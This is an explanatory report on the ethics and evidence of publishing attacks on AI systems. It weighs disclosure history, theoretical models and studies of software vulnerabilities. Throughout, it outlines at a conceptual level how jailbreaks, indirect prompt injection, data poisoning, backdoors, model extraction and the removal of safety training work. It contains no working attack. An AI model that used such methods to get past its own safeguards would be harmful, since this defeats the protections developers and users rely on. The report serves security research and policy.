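# Does Publishing Attacks on AI Systems Help Attackers More Than Defenders?

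## What is attack research, and why do safety researchers do it?

Attack research is the branch of computer security in which researchers look for and demonstrate ways to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems fail, leak information or misbehave. They usually publish their work as an attack paper, whose main contribution is such a method or an improvement to one. A defense paper offers a way to prevent, detect, limit or rule out the failures. Many people who write attack papers want AI systems to be safer, but anyone can read the papers, including people who intend misuse, which is the deliberate use of an AI system, or of knowledge about one, to cause harm. Security researchers call such knowledge dual use because people can use it both to protect and to harm. The dispute over whether publishing it helps attackers more than defenders is older than computers.

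### The main kinds of attack

Much of the modern literature starts from image classifiers, programs that label pictures. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, inputs deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets them wrong. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) gives the example of a cat that a model labels a dog after changes to a few pixels that a person would hardly notice. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), mentions more dangerous cases. Some altered images led classifiers to read stop signs as speed limit signs, and others made autonomous vehicles swerve into oncoming lanes.

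Chatbots and other language models brought new kinds of attack. One is the jailbreak, an input that gets a model to give help its developer trained it to refuse. Suppose a school's tutoring model is trained to give hints but refuse to give full answers. If a pupil gets the answers by asking for a short play in which a teacher reads them aloud, the pupil has jailbroken the model.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is usually someone other than the user. The attacker diverts the model from the user's task by hiding instructions in material the model will read. For example, a recipe site might contain invisible text telling AI assistants to recommend one brand of flour, so a person who asks for a summary of the recipe also gets an advertisement. Vassilev and colleagues call this indirect prompt injection, to distinguish it from text the user types.

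Other attacks, known as poisoning, tamper with the data a model learns from. If someone adds enough photographs of tulips labeled "rose" to a training set, a gardening app built on that data will confuse the two flowers. A subtler form, the backdoor, leaves the model working normally until a chosen trigger appears, such as a small yellow square in the corner of the picture.

Extraction works in the opposite direction, using the finished model to learn what went into it. An outsider might get a poetry model to reproduce a poem from its training set word for word, or might only work out that the poem was in the set. Even the second result matters if the record is medical, and Zhang notes that training sets often contain medical records. Attackers can also extract the model itself. Someone who asks a bird-identification service to label thousands of photographs can train a rough copy of the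 service on those labels.

The last kind of attack removes a model's safety training. Developers usually train a language model to refuse certain requests late in its training, but anyone who has the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior, can undo this by training it further. For example, a model trained not to swear will swear again after further training on text full of swearing. A model that has lost its refusal of harmful requests in this way is called an uncensored model.

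### Hosted and open-weight models

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle when the attack occurs, and the attacker's goals, access and knowledge. Access depends mainly on how the developer releases the model, and it is central to much of the evidence later in this report.

Users reach a hosted model only through its developer's service. The developer can retrain the model, filter its inputs and outputs, keep logs and close accounts. If a researcher publishes a jailbreak, the developer can respond with a change that reaches every user at once, though the change may not work.

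The developer of an open-weight model publishes its parameters for anyone to download, and cannot recall or patch those copies. The developer may release a better version, but nobody has to install it, and someone intent on misuse has good reason to keep the old one. Filters also offer less protection, because whoever runs the copy decides whether to use them. Removing safety training is mainly an open-weight problem for the same reason. Some developers sell further training on their hosted models, but they can inspect the data customers supply.

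Open weights also help defenders. Outside researchers can examine the model's internal workings, test protections without asking permission, and repeat one another's experiments on a model that stays the same, whereas a hosted model can change halfway through a study.

### Why defenders attack their own systems

The basic case for attack research is that defenses need to be tested. Someone who proposes a defense claims that a whole class of attacks will fail, while someone who proposes an attack claims only that it works. Zhang describes defensive claims as implicitly universal, while attack claims "need only be existential." One working attack therefore refutes a defense, but one failed attack is little evidence that the defense holds. Confidence in a defense has to come from many serious attempts to break it, and should depend on the skill and effort that went into them.

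For this reason, researchers put the most weight on adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the specific defense and designs the attack to defeat it. For example, a filter that blocks a list of rude words will pass any test that uses only those words, but it fails when someone who knows about the list misspells one.

Some defenses come with a mathematical proof that no alteration below a certain size can change the model's answer. Proofs reduce the dependence on trial and error but don't remove it, because someone must first decide which alterations the proof should cover. Zhang points out that researchers working on such guarantees draw on earlier attack research to make that decision. Attack research can also reassure people by showing that a threat is weaker than earlier papers suggested. Zhang cites a survey by Jiacheng Du and colleagues that found this for some attempts to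 reconstruct private training data from the updates that devices send when they train a model jointly.

In *La cryptographie militaire*, an 1883 article in a French military journal, Auguste Kerckhoffs described a field in which people had stopped attacking their own systems. French scholars and professors were recommending ciphers for use in war that a moderately experienced codebreaker could solve in under an hour. He blamed this misplaced confidence partly on a complete absence of serious work on codebreaking. He told of a coded dispatch that reached the war ministry during the Russo-Turkish war, while the head of the cipher office was away. The minister did not know the key, so he asked a staff officer to try without it, and the officer read the message within hours. Kerckhoffs wanted officers to learn codebreaking. Until they did, he argued, they would keep making the blunders that give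 away the key to even the best ciphers.

### Secrecy, ciphers and locks

The same article contains the rule Kerckhoffs is remembered for, the second of his six requirements for a military cipher. The system must not need secrecy, and it must be able to fall into enemy hands without causing trouble. By "the system" he meant the tables, codebooks and devices, but not the key, which stays secret. He reasoned that an army has to give codebooks to many people and may lose one in any engagement. He wrote that the ministry should accept only a method that military schools could teach openly and neighboring countries could copy. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the rule to "the enemy knows the system." Petitcolas (2023), in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle*, draws the general lesson that every secret is a possible point of failure, so designers should keep secrets few and easy to replace.

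This is a rule for people who design systems. It is much less help in deciding whether to publish a break in a system that others already rely on. Kerckhoffs touched on that problem when he defended his own article. He cited a pamphleteer who in 1793 had published the keys to royalist ciphers to destroy a weapon of the Republic's secret enemies. The pamphleteer meant to hurt the people who used the ciphers, whereas Kerckhoffs was exposing the ciphers of his own side. He didn't think this made him a bad citizen, since foreign enemies could one day exploit the weakness all too easily. But his article helped France only if the army replaced its ciphers before those enemies used what he had written.

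Locksmiths had argued over the same point thirty years earlier. In 1851 the American Alfred Charles Hobbs came to London to represent a rival lock firm at the Great Exhibition, an international fair of industry. On July 22, before witnesses, he opened a lock by the well-known maker Chubb on a strong-room door in 25 minutes, then relocked it in seven. He then picked a padlock that another firm, Bramah, had displayed for decades in its Piccadilly window with an offer of 200 guineas to anyone who could pick it. This took him 51 hours over 16 days, and the arbitrators awarded him the money.

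Two years later, *Rudimentary Treatise on the Construction of Locks* made the case for publicity. George Dodd compiled the book largely from Hobbs's materials, so it is hardly a neutral source, but its argument is still the standard one. According to the book, rogues "are very keen in their profession" and already know more than locksmiths could teach them. The modern term for this is counterfactual possession, meaning that attackers would have the knowledge even if nobody had published it. Honest owners, however, may not know that their locks are weak, and exposure pushes inventors to make better ones.

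The makers disputed the tests. Bramah complained that nobody had watched Hobbs at work, and that he had screwed an apparatus to the wood around the lock, which a burglar could not have done to an iron door unnoticed. The firm also admitted that when it took the forty-year-old padlock apart, it found three ways in which it was inferior to the locks it now sold. Bramah put the padlock back in the window with improvements, and Chubb brought out three new designs.

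Even Hobbs and Dodd withheld some details. In a footnote on a new lock by Edmund Denison, they say that a dexterous thief with occasional access to the open lock might make a false key, but they decline to describe how. They add that Denison would explain his countermeasure privately to manufacturers. This was an early form of managed access, the practice of giving people sensitive details only after checking their identity and purpose.

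Evidence in *The spectacle of security* (Churchill, 2015), which draws on press cuttings and accounts in Chubb's archive, suggests that burglars rarely picked good locks. A writer in *The Times* had feared that a taste for lock-picking would spread to the wrong class of person, and some journalists left Hobbs's methods out of their reports. Yet in 1853, according to the newspaper in Wolverhampton, a lock-making town, there was no known robbery in which anyone had picked a Chubb lock. The safe-maker George Price made numerous inquiries and could not find one thief who had picked a good modern lock of any make. A decade later he reviewed 36 recent safe-breakings and found that thieves had picked the lock in two. The thieves in the great railway bullion robbery of 1855 had copied the keys. In 1865 a gang at a jeweler's in Cornhill hammered wedges into the frame of the safe instead of picking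 its lock.

This record doesn't fully support either side. Publicity did not produce a wave of lock-picking burglars, but it also looks doubtful that burglars already knew how to pick such locks, since they seem hardly ever to have done it. Inventors did respond, and patent applications for locks rose in the 1850s, although an 1852 reform of patent law also encouraged them. Churchill argues that the contests led makers to focus on locks and neglect the safes themselves. If that is right, public attacks improved the locks, while thieves attacked other parts of the safe.

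### Three questions about harm

People who argue about publication are often answering different questions. One is whether publishing one more paper does net harm, given everything already in print. To answer it, it helps to know whether attackers already had the method or would soon have found it, whether something easier works just as well, how much uplift (extra ability to cause harm) the paper gives readers, and whether any developer changed a system because of it. Zhang suggests that in areas researchers have studied for years, such as adversarial examples, another attack may be worth less than a stronger mitigation.

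Whether attack research as a whole has done net harm is a separate question from whether a single paper has. Answering it means imagining a field in which nobody had published any attacks, which might have been as overconfident as the French army's cipher experts. Relevant evidence includes comparisons between more open and more secretive fields, and the record of whether attacks led to lasting defenses. The answers to the two questions can differ. The hundredth jailbreak may help only a few attackers even if the first ten were indispensable to defenders. Or each paper may help attackers very little, while the whole collection helps them a great deal once somebody has sorted it and packaged it into tools.

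The effect of publishing an attack can also change over time. Attackers and defenders get the method on the same day, but a repair takes longer, so a paper may do harm in its first months and good over several years. The useful evidence is how long it takes after publication for the first misuse to occur, the first fix to appear, and most users to get that fix. For copies of an open-weight model already in circulation, most users may never get it. Similarly, an improved Chubb lock did nothing for a door until its owner bought one. The theory of disclosure addresses which conditions favor attackers or defenders.

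These effects are hard to measure directly. An investigator who finds a jailbreak on a criminal's computer usually cannot tell whether it came from a paper, a forum or trial and error. Prevented harm cannot be counted either. Price's failure to find lock-pickers could mean that the locks were good, that burglars lacked the skill or that they had easier ways in, and a count of robberies cannot distinguish between these explanations.

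Chubb's lock had a "detector" that caught and held any part of the mechanism that an intruder lifted too high, so that the owner would learn of the attempt. Hobbs and Dodd report that Hobbs opened the lock without disturbing the detector. The developer of a hosted model can similarly use its logs to detect attacks, but only those that its monitoring recognizes. A downloaded model may keep no log, and if it does, the person running the model decides who sees it.

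## What decides whether a published attack helps attackers or defenders?

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity*, a message to a mailing list of security researchers, Swire (2004) concluded that two contradictory slogans about disclosure are both often wrong. One is "there is no security through obscurity", which computer security experts say, and the other is "loose lips sink ships", from the Second World War.

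Peter Swire, an American law professor, built a model of when secrecy helps. According to the synopsis in Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, its two variables are how much disclosure helps attackers by revealing a weakness they would have missed, and how much it helps defenders by teaching them a repair or alerting more of them. Each can be low or high, which gives four cases. In the open-source case, disclosure helps defenders a lot and attackers little, because many programmers can inspect the code and suggest repairs. The military case is the reverse, since an army that published a map of its minefields would help the enemy and learn very little from outsiders. Swire calls disclosures that help both sides a lot "information sharing"; a warning to thousands of banks about a new fraud might be an example. He calls those that help neither side much, such as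 a street map, "public domain".

Secrecy also works better against an attacker's first attempt than against the hundredth. Attackers can probe firewalls, mass-market software and ciphers easily and repeatedly, learning from each failure, so Swire expected secrecy to protect these less well than it protects a military base. Aitel (2004), in *Security & Obscurity*, quotes Swire's response to the objection that an attacker can run any program as often as necessary. Swire said this may not hold when the program runs on someone else's system, as hosted AI models do and downloaded ones don't. The security writer Shostack, in *Swire on Disclosure*, objected that it is hard to estimate how much attackers learn, and that defenders who guess too low will make bad decisions. Swire agreed that how much attackers learn is often hard to estimate.

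Shapiro and Siegel (2010), in *Is this Paper Dangerous?*, asked when a government should release information that terrorists could use. In their model, both sides race to search a finite set of weak points, the government to repair them and the terrorists to attack them. General information, such as data on how a power grid works, speeds up both searches, so the result depends on which side uses it better. If the government finds and repairs weak points much faster, release can reduce the expected damage even though it also helps the terrorists, because the government repairs more weak points the longer the terrorists search.

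One of their examples is a US border system that checked visitors' fingerprints against those of known terrorists. Two outside researchers used published data on fingerprint readers to show that terrorists could get past the system by making their prints harder to read. They also found that scanning more fingers from anyone with poor-quality prints would fix the problem, even if terrorists knew about it. The government was adopting a version of this remedy.

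Shapiro and Siegel argue that releasing information about a known weak point makes terrorists more likely to know about the target, but can make an attack on it less likely to succeed. The case for release is stronger when terrorists probably know already and when openness would improve the defense a lot. Publicity can also push a target's owners to act. For example, reports by congressional auditors on poor security at nuclear power plants helped overcome the industry's resistance to stricter standards.

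A jailbreak of one named model resembles this kind of information. The researcher knows which developer to tell, so a private report may provide most of the benefit of publishing. A new general method of attack is different, because nobody knows in advance which outsiders could devise a defense. However, the race favors defenders only if there are few enough weak points to fix. If a model has a practically endless supply of jailbreaks, attackers may always have another one to use, even as developers repair them one at a time.

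### GPT-2 and Grover

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write several coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) listed possible misuses, including misleading news, impersonation and spam. The company called its decision "an experiment in responsible disclosure." In software security, responsible disclosure means telling a program's maker about a flaw before telling the public. OpenAI released a small version immediately and larger ones later, for a total of four sizes over nine months (*The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, 2023). During this process, called staged release, OpenAI and outside partners studied the risks. OpenAI acknowledged that some other researchers could reproduce the model, but thought that withholding it would limit how many did so at first and give people time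 to discuss the consequences.

*Defending Against Neural Fake News* (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019) argued for releasing models that can write fake news. The team had built Grover, which writes fake news articles with headlines and bylines, to study how to defend against them. Human raters gave articles from propaganda websites an average trustworthiness score of 2.19 out of 3, and 2.42 after Grover had rewritten them. The team then trained detectors on 5,000 Grover articles and many real ones. The best of the other detectors told real from fake with 73 percent accuracy, while Grover itself reached 92 percent. The team concluded that keeping generators private would leave defenders with little recourse.

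Rowan Zellers gave further reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. He thought that Grover wasn't good enough to do significant damage, and that a serious adversary could train it for only about $35,000. His team published the code and the smaller versions, and initially gave the largest to more than 30 research teams that applied.

Zellers expected serious adversaries to train a generator larger than Grover, but detection got worse when the generator was larger than the detector. The smallest Grover recognized the largest one's articles with 71 percent accuracy, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The detector would therefore have been weakest against the adversary Zellers worried about most. Public generators still had some value when the attacker used a different model. When defenders had few samples from the attacker's model, adding samples from a weaker Grover raised detection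 accuracy from around 50 percent to around 78 percent.

Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, observed that both sides of the debate over publishing AI research had borrowed ideas from software security. For example, two master's students at Brown University replicated GPT-2 and published their version to show that partial release was futile. One of them criticized OpenAI for delaying by several months, when disclosure of software flaws is often delayed by about a month. A software company uses that month to write a patch, but no patch could fix the public's readiness to believe fluent text. Shevlane and Dafoe wanted a way to tell which lessons from one field apply to another.

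### The factors on each side

Their framework compares how much a publication helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. One factor for attackers is counterfactual possession, the chance that they would get the method without the paper, either by discovering it themselves or by learning it from other attackers. The higher that chance, the less the paper helps them.

The other factor is whether attackers can use the published research. They have to notice the paper and understand it, and they may also need money, equipment or skills that no paper can supply. Sometimes they can use defensive research to improve an attack, since a detector's design shows what to evade. The Grover team saw this when it ran Grover's articles through a detector and kept only those that passed. These were harder to detect, unless the detector could train on many of them.

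Publication matters most to people of moderate skill, because the least skilled can't use the result and the most skilled would have found it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe call this range the "Goldilocks zone."

What a researcher releases affects which attackers benefit. A new insight most helps highly capable attackers who had nearly found it themselves. Code is more useful to less capable attackers, since experts could rebuild it from the paper. Trained weights help people who can't afford the training, and a finished tool helps even people with hardly any skill. A researcher could therefore publish the principle of a new jailbreak and withhold the program that automates it. This gives only limited protection, because a paper without code often prompts others to write some, and coding models now make that easier.

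The same two factors apply to defenders. A developer who already knows about a flaw learns nothing from a paper on it. Shevlane and Dafoe thought this likely where the defender is a large technology company with many AI researchers. Warning defenders is most useful when a system has many hidden weaknesses and they don't know which ones matter, and redundant when there is only one obvious way to misuse a technology.

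Three more factors apply only to defense. Publication has to bring more people to work on a solution, an effective solution has to exist, and it has to be cheap enough to spread. Publishing a blueprint for a uranium centrifuge fails the second condition, because it doesn't help anyone build a better bomb shelter. Master-keyed locks fail the third, because the solution is too expensive. In 2003 the researcher Matt Blaze published a way to derive a building's master key from one ordinary key, and locksmiths accused him of being irresponsible. The only completely effective remedy he knew of was to give up the master-key system, which owners would have had to do building by building.

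Publishing software flaws is comparatively helpful to defenders. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks that fully removes the flaw and can reach users automatically. Attackers also have a fair chance of finding the flaw even if nobody publishes it. Shevlane and Dafoe argued that AI misuse is harder to defend against because it often exploits social habits. They cited criminals who used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the telephone. Recognizing people by their voices is a useful habit, and nobody can make an entire society give it up. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research will do security more harm than good in a significant fraction of cases, and more often than publishing computer security research does. They did not weigh the other benefits of open science, so even a net loss of security would not settle whether to publish.

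### A calculation with invented numbers

The framework contains no numbers, but a short calculation shows how its factors interact. Suppose *N* people want to misuse a model and can use a published attack. A share *c* of them would have had the attack even without publication. Each person who has it does *h* more units of harm a week than they could with the next easiest method. The developer takes *T* weeks to fix the flaw after publication, but would take *S* weeks without publication because it would have to discover the flaw first.

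Publication adds the harm that the newcomers do before the fix, which is *N*(1 − *c*)*hT*. It prevents the harm that the other attackers would have done between week *T* and week *S*, which is *Nch*(*S* − *T*). Subtracting the harm prevented from the harm added gives:

net harm = *Nh*(*T* − *cS*)

Publication therefore reduces harm when *c*, the share of attackers who already have the method, is greater than *T*/*S*, the repair time divided by the time the flaw would otherwise have lasted. When more attackers already have the method, publication gives it to fewer new ones, and a fix stops more existing ones.

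All the numbers in this example are invented. There are 100 capable attackers, 20 of whom would have the attack even without publication. Each attacker who has it does one unit of harm a week, and the example covers one year. The developer of a hosted model fixes the flaw two weeks after publication, but would have taken 26 weeks without publication. An open-weight model gets no fix in either case.

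| | Hosted model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| Harm added | 80 × 2 = 160 | 80 × 52 = 4,160 |
| Harm prevented | 20 × 24 = 480 | 0 |
| Net harm | −320 | +4,160 |

Publishing the same paper reduces harm in one case and greatly increases it in the other. The hosted result is fairly sensitive to the assumptions. If only 5 of the 100 attackers already had the method, publication would add 70 units of net harm. If 20 had it but the fix took eight weeks, publication would add 280. The number of attackers can also change. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* reports that full disclosure of software flaws speeds up the spread of attacks.

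For the open-weight model, publication cannot reduce harm at any value of *c*, because there is no fix for it to speed up. At best, it adds no harm, which happens when every capable attacker already has the method. But the estimate of 4,160 may be far too high. Anyone who can strip the safety training from a downloaded model has little use for a new jailbreak, so *h* could be close to zero. The calculation also leaves out that the paper might help developers build safer models later.

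A hosted model's weights can also become public. Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted model, planning to release the weights later. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*.

The calculation also suggests that publication should be compared with private reporting rather than silence. If the researcher reports the hosted model's flaw privately and the developer still fixes it in two weeks, the total harm is 40 units, compared with 200 for immediate publication and 520 for silence. Most of the gain comes from telling the developer. Publicity helps when other developers have the same flaw or when this one would ignore a private report, which is a real possibility. Cybersecurity Wiki's *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* explains that Swire's later work distinguished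 a company's security motive for disclosure from its competitive motive, and warned that private incentives can diverge widely from what is best for society.

### "Someone else will publish it anyway"

Researchers often defend risky publications by saying that another group would soon have published the same thing, and in the case of GPT-2 they had some evidence. *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a news item about the staged release, reports that OpenAI knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. OpenAI considered the likelihood and timing of replication when it decided to release the second-smallest version.

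Shevlane and Dafoe want researchers to leave this argument out of the decision and ask instead, "what decision would I want rolled out across the whole field?" To see why, suppose in the open-weight example that ten groups have found the attack, and each expects another to publish within four weeks. Each calculates that staying silent would prevent only four weeks of added harm, or 320 units, so it publishes. If all ten had stayed silent, they would have prevented 4,160 units of harm over the year.

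One reply is that a lone researcher does not set policy for the field. If the other nine groups are going to publish, a group that stays silent prevents 320 units of harm and loses the credit, even if a different rule would be better for the field.

This reply is correct, but it supports a weaker conclusion than the people who use it usually want. If others will soon publish the attack, defenders will soon get the benefits anyway, so an author who dismisses the harm on these grounds can't also claim the benefits. Four weeks may also matter, since the developer in the hosted example needs only two weeks for a fix. Researchers also influence each other. Some of the groups that replicated GPT-2 chose a staged release too, and OpenAI's restraint may have influenced them, though they may have had the same worries independently.

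Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This exclusion is harder to accept, because a method already in print stays there whatever rule the field adopts. A prediction about future papers is different because researchers can make it come true by acting on it.

Their related advice, to judge a line of research and not just a single paper, is more convincing. Some critics of OpenAI's caution had said GPT-2 was too hard to steer to be useful for propaganda. Within months, Grover and another model could generate text to fit a given headline.

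Someone also has to make any rule that covers the whole field. Zellers had released Grover, but his view on this was close to Shevlane and Dafoe's. He was unhappy that his team alone had decided who could have the largest version, and he called for community norms that would discourage the "premature release of attacks without accompanied defenses."

### Attacks on AI and misuse of AI

Shevlane and Dafoe were writing mainly about research that gives people a new capability, such as generating text or imitating voices. An attack paper describes a flaw in an AI system, so some of their premises don't apply well to it.

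Shevlane and Dafoe's main premise was that the weakness lies in society, where it is hard to repair. An attack paper describes a weakness in a model, which researchers can report to the developer. For hosted models, this makes the comparison with software much better than it was for GPT-2. The comparison still isn't exact, because Shevlane and Dafoe assume that a software patch fully removes the flaw, while a developer who blocks one published jailbreak may leave in place whatever made it possible. In that case, *T* is two weeks for the examples in the paper and much longer for variations on them. Harm can also continue outside the model, since a fraudulent letter written with a jailbroken model works on its reader in the same way as any other fraudulent letter. That is the kind of social problem Shevlane and Dafoe described.

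They also expected few people outside the research community to be able to come up with the original insights in AI papers. That expectation fits attacks that require expertise in how models work internally, but it fits jailbreaks in ordinary language much less well, because anyone with an account can look for them by trial and error. For these jailbreaks, *c* may be high, which favors publication if a fix follows.

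The effect of publishing an attack also depends on whether the victim or the attacker runs the model. In a prompt injection, it is usually the victim. A firm that uses an open-weight model to sort its email, for example, has good reason to install a better version or add a filter, so a published attack can lead to repairs. Someone who jailbreaks a downloaded model is the attacker and doesn't want it repaired. The open-weight column in the table describes the jailbreak case. Prompt injection is closer to the case of Blaze's locks, whose owners wanted security but had to pay for the replacements themselves.

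Shevlane and Dafoe's doubts about detection only partly apply to attacks on AI systems. They pointed out that detecting artificial voices might require surveillance of telephone calls and a lot of computing power. The developer of a hosted model already processes every request, so monitoring for attacks is easier to add, although it still costs money and raises privacy concerns. Shevlane and Dafoe's other doubt, that attackers can practice against a detector until they get past it, applies fully, especially if attackers can download a copy of the detector.

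## What does the record of software flaws show?

For ordinary software, researchers have estimated how fast developers repair a published flaw, how many attackers already knew about it, and how many others begin to exploit it. Some people in software security favor full disclosure, which means publishing the details immediately, sometimes with code that exploits the flaw, even if no patch exists. Others want the vendor to have a patch ready first.

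### How vendors and attackers react

One argument for full disclosure is that vendors are slow to act on private reports. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2006), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patching Behavior*, tested this with records from SecurityFocus, a security website, and CERT/CC, a US center that passes reports of flaws to vendors. They estimated that disclosure made vendors 137 percent more likely to release a patch, and that instant disclosure brought the patch forward by almost 29 days. Vendors responded more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not handled, which the team thought might reflect CERT/CC's close contacts with vendors and the value of its analysis. If so, a good private channel can also speed up patches.

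Getting a patch 29 days sooner is worthwhile only if attackers don't do more damage in the meantime. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) used honeypots to study attackers. Honeypots are computers with no legitimate use, so any traffic reaching them is suspect. Fourteen honeypots running several operating systems recorded traffic during nine periods of about a week each between November 2002 and December 2003. The researchers picked 328 flaws at random from a public database and used known attack signatures to count attempts to exploit each one. Some of the flaws were still secret when the honeypots recorded the traffic.

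Attackers tried to exploit only 44 of the 328 flaws. The data has one record per flaw for each period, and 153 of these records contain attacks. In 37 of those, nobody had yet published the flaw, so some attackers evidently didn't need the publication.

The team then compared changes in attacks on published flaws with changes in attacks on secret ones over the same periods. By this method, publication added 0.74 attacks per computer per day, and patching a published flaw removed 0.48. Both figures are unreliable because the team's table lists a fall in attacks on published flaws between two of the periods, from 2.24 a day to 0.28, as an increase. With the sign corrected, the effect of publication drops to about 0.25 and the effect of patching almost disappears.

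The team's regressions do not depend on that table. In one, the team compared each flaw with itself over time and found about 0.11 more attacks a day after publication, and a further 0.17 after a patch was released. A more elaborate version, which accounted for the age of the flaw and of the patch, also showed more attacks after publication, but fewer attacks on patched flaws than on published flaws without a patch. The evidence that publication attracts attacks is fairly consistent, though the size of the effect is uncertain. Whether a patch appears to attract or deter attacks depends on the method.

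Arora and colleagues concluded that attackers also learn from patches and expect many users to install them late. In their study, when a vendor published a flaw and its patch together, the first attack came after 16 days on average, compared with 40 days when there was no patch. If attackers do learn from patches, it is hard for a vendor to repair widely used software without disclosing the flaw. The team acknowledged other limits. The study counted attempted attacks rather than damage, and honeypots attract many trivial attacks but miss those aimed at a particular organization.

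*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared full disclosure of software flaws with limited disclosure. It found that after full disclosure, attacks spread faster and reached more of the target population, and the risk of a first attack was higher. But according to a course summary from Temple University, the total volume of attacks was the same. Full disclosure moved attacks earlier and shortened the period in which attackers used the flaw. Earlier attacks are probably worse, since fewer defenders have installed a patch by then, but the difference is smaller than a count of attacks in the first weeks would suggest.

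### Rescorla's argument against looking for flaws

In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, the security researcher Eric Rescorla asked whether looking for software flaws is worthwhile at all. He imagined a researcher who is the first to find a flaw. If she reports it, the vendor releases a patch and an advisory, and attackers then break into the many computers whose owners haven't installed the patch. If she says nothing, there is no damage unless an attacker finds the same flaw. That attacker would use it privately until someone noticed, and then the vendor would release a patch and an advisory, and attacks on unpatched computers would follow as before.

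Let *r* be the chance that an attacker rediscovers the flaw. Reporting it reduces the expected damage only if:

*r* × (private damage + public damage) > public damage

If private use does a tenth as much damage as public use, *r* has to be above 91 percent for reporting the flaw to reduce the expected damage. If the two do equal damage, *r* still has to be above 50 percent. Rescorla expected private use to do less damage, because fewer attackers would know about the flaw and heavy use would expose it.

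He had no direct data on *r*, so he inferred it from how quickly researchers were using up the supply of flaws. If a program has a limited number of flaws and people keep removing them, new ones should become harder to find, and anyone who keeps looking will probably find any given flaw eventually. But if the discovery rate stays constant for years, the supply is practically endless and two people are very unlikely to find the same flaw.

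Rescorla took his data from a database run by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. He studied four operating systems, including Windows NT 4.0 and Solaris 2.5.1, and found no significant decline in the rate of flaw discovery in any of them. He also grouped 1,391 flaws by the year he estimated programmers had introduced them. Of the four years he tested, only 1999 showed a clear decline. When he pooled all the data, which exaggerated the decline, people still took about two and a half years to find half the flaws.

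Even if attackers eventually found every flaw, silence would postpone the damage, and economists usually treat later damage as less costly. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, discovery by an attacker would have to cost at least 12 percent more than a report by a researcher for the report to be worthwhile. At 12 percent a year, it would have to cost about 52 percent more. Rescorla concluded that the evidence did not justify the effort spent on finding flaws. He suggested moving some of that effort into faster patching, user education and better ways to recover from attacks.

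His conclusion was narrower than his paper's title. It applied to publishing "new instances of known classes of vulnerability." He thought that research into new classes of flaw, or into automatic ways to find flaws and defend against them, might well be worthwhile. He also accepted that finding flaws might be worthwhile if vendors could fix them without disclosing them.

### A test on OpenBSD

Ozment and Schechter's *Milk or Wine* tested Rescorla's claim about the supply of flaws by studying OpenBSD, a free operating system whose developers have long made security a priority. They chose it partly because if flaws were not running out there, they were presumably not running out in less careful projects. OpenBSD also keeps a public record of every change to its code, so they could trace each flaw to the version that introduced it, while Rescorla had to rely on a database that often left out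 older versions.

Researchers counted 140 flaws reported in a piece of software over seven and a half years, 87 of which were already present in the version they started with. Reports of these older flaws fell from 58 in the first half of the period to 28 in the second. The 95 percent confidence intervals, 43 to 73 and 18 to 38, do not overlap. The researchers used a statistical model to estimate that people had found about two-thirds of the older flaws by the end.

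So the supply of flaws shrank, but slowly. People took at least 2.6 years to report half of the older flaws, and at least 61 percent of the code in the last version had not changed since the first. The study could not measure how hard people were looking, so reports may have fallen partly because skilled researchers had moved on to other programs.

In *Does OpenBSD and Firefox's Security Improve with Time?*, Shi, Zou and colleagues later extended the OpenBSD data to 22 years and 263 flaws, and added 1,630 flaws in the web browser Firefox. Both programs became more secure with age. But newer code was not necessarily safer than older code, which suggests that the improvement came more from removing old flaws than from developers learning to avoid new ones.

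This weakens Rescorla's argument but does not settle the dispute over publication. Flaws become scarcer because developers fix them, and developers can sometimes do that without publicity. Before the study began, OpenBSD's developers audited the system and fixed many flaws without reporting them. The study supports looking for flaws and fixing them, at least in a project that takes the work seriously, but it does not show that publishing the details was necessary.

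### How often two people find the same flaw

Rescorla's indirect estimate of *r* also assumed that people find flaws in random order. In a 2004 mailing-list exchange, another participant objected that, in his experience, other people were likely to find the same bugs he did. Rescorla replied that the question was open and needed more study. The objection is serious because people who use the same tools and follow the same fashions may keep finding the same flaws, even in a program with thousands of others.

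Two teams later measured rediscovery directly. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study for the research organization RAND, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart (2017) studied a private collection of more than 200 zero-days, or flaws unknown to the vendor. They estimated that outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7 percent of such a collection within a year. The average time between a flaw's private discovery and its public disclosure was 6.9 years, according to Defense Daily's *RAND study finds zero day software vulnerabilities lifespan almost seven years*. In *Taking Stock*, Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris (2017) looked for duplicate reports among more than 4,300 flaws, mainly in web browsers and Android. They estimated that 15 to 20 percent of flaws were independently rediscovered within a year.

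The two figures measure different things. RAND's collection came from people who specialized in finding flaws that others would miss, and the study could not count outsiders who found a flaw and kept it secret. Herr, Schneier and Morris studied popular programs that many people were searching at once. The right figure for a particular flaw depends on how hard it is to find. If a researcher found a flaw in an afternoon with a common tool, other people will probably find it too.

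Neither rate is high enough to make a strong case for immediate publication. In the earlier example of a hosted model, where publication brings a fix after two weeks instead of 26, publication reduces harm only if more than 7.7 percent of attackers would have had the attack anyway. RAND's rate gives about a 3 percent chance that at least one outsider finds a given flaw within 26 weeks, and the rates in *Taking Stock* give 8 to 11 percent. The expected share of all attackers who have the flaw must be lower than these chances, and the outsider who finds it is often a researcher who reports it.

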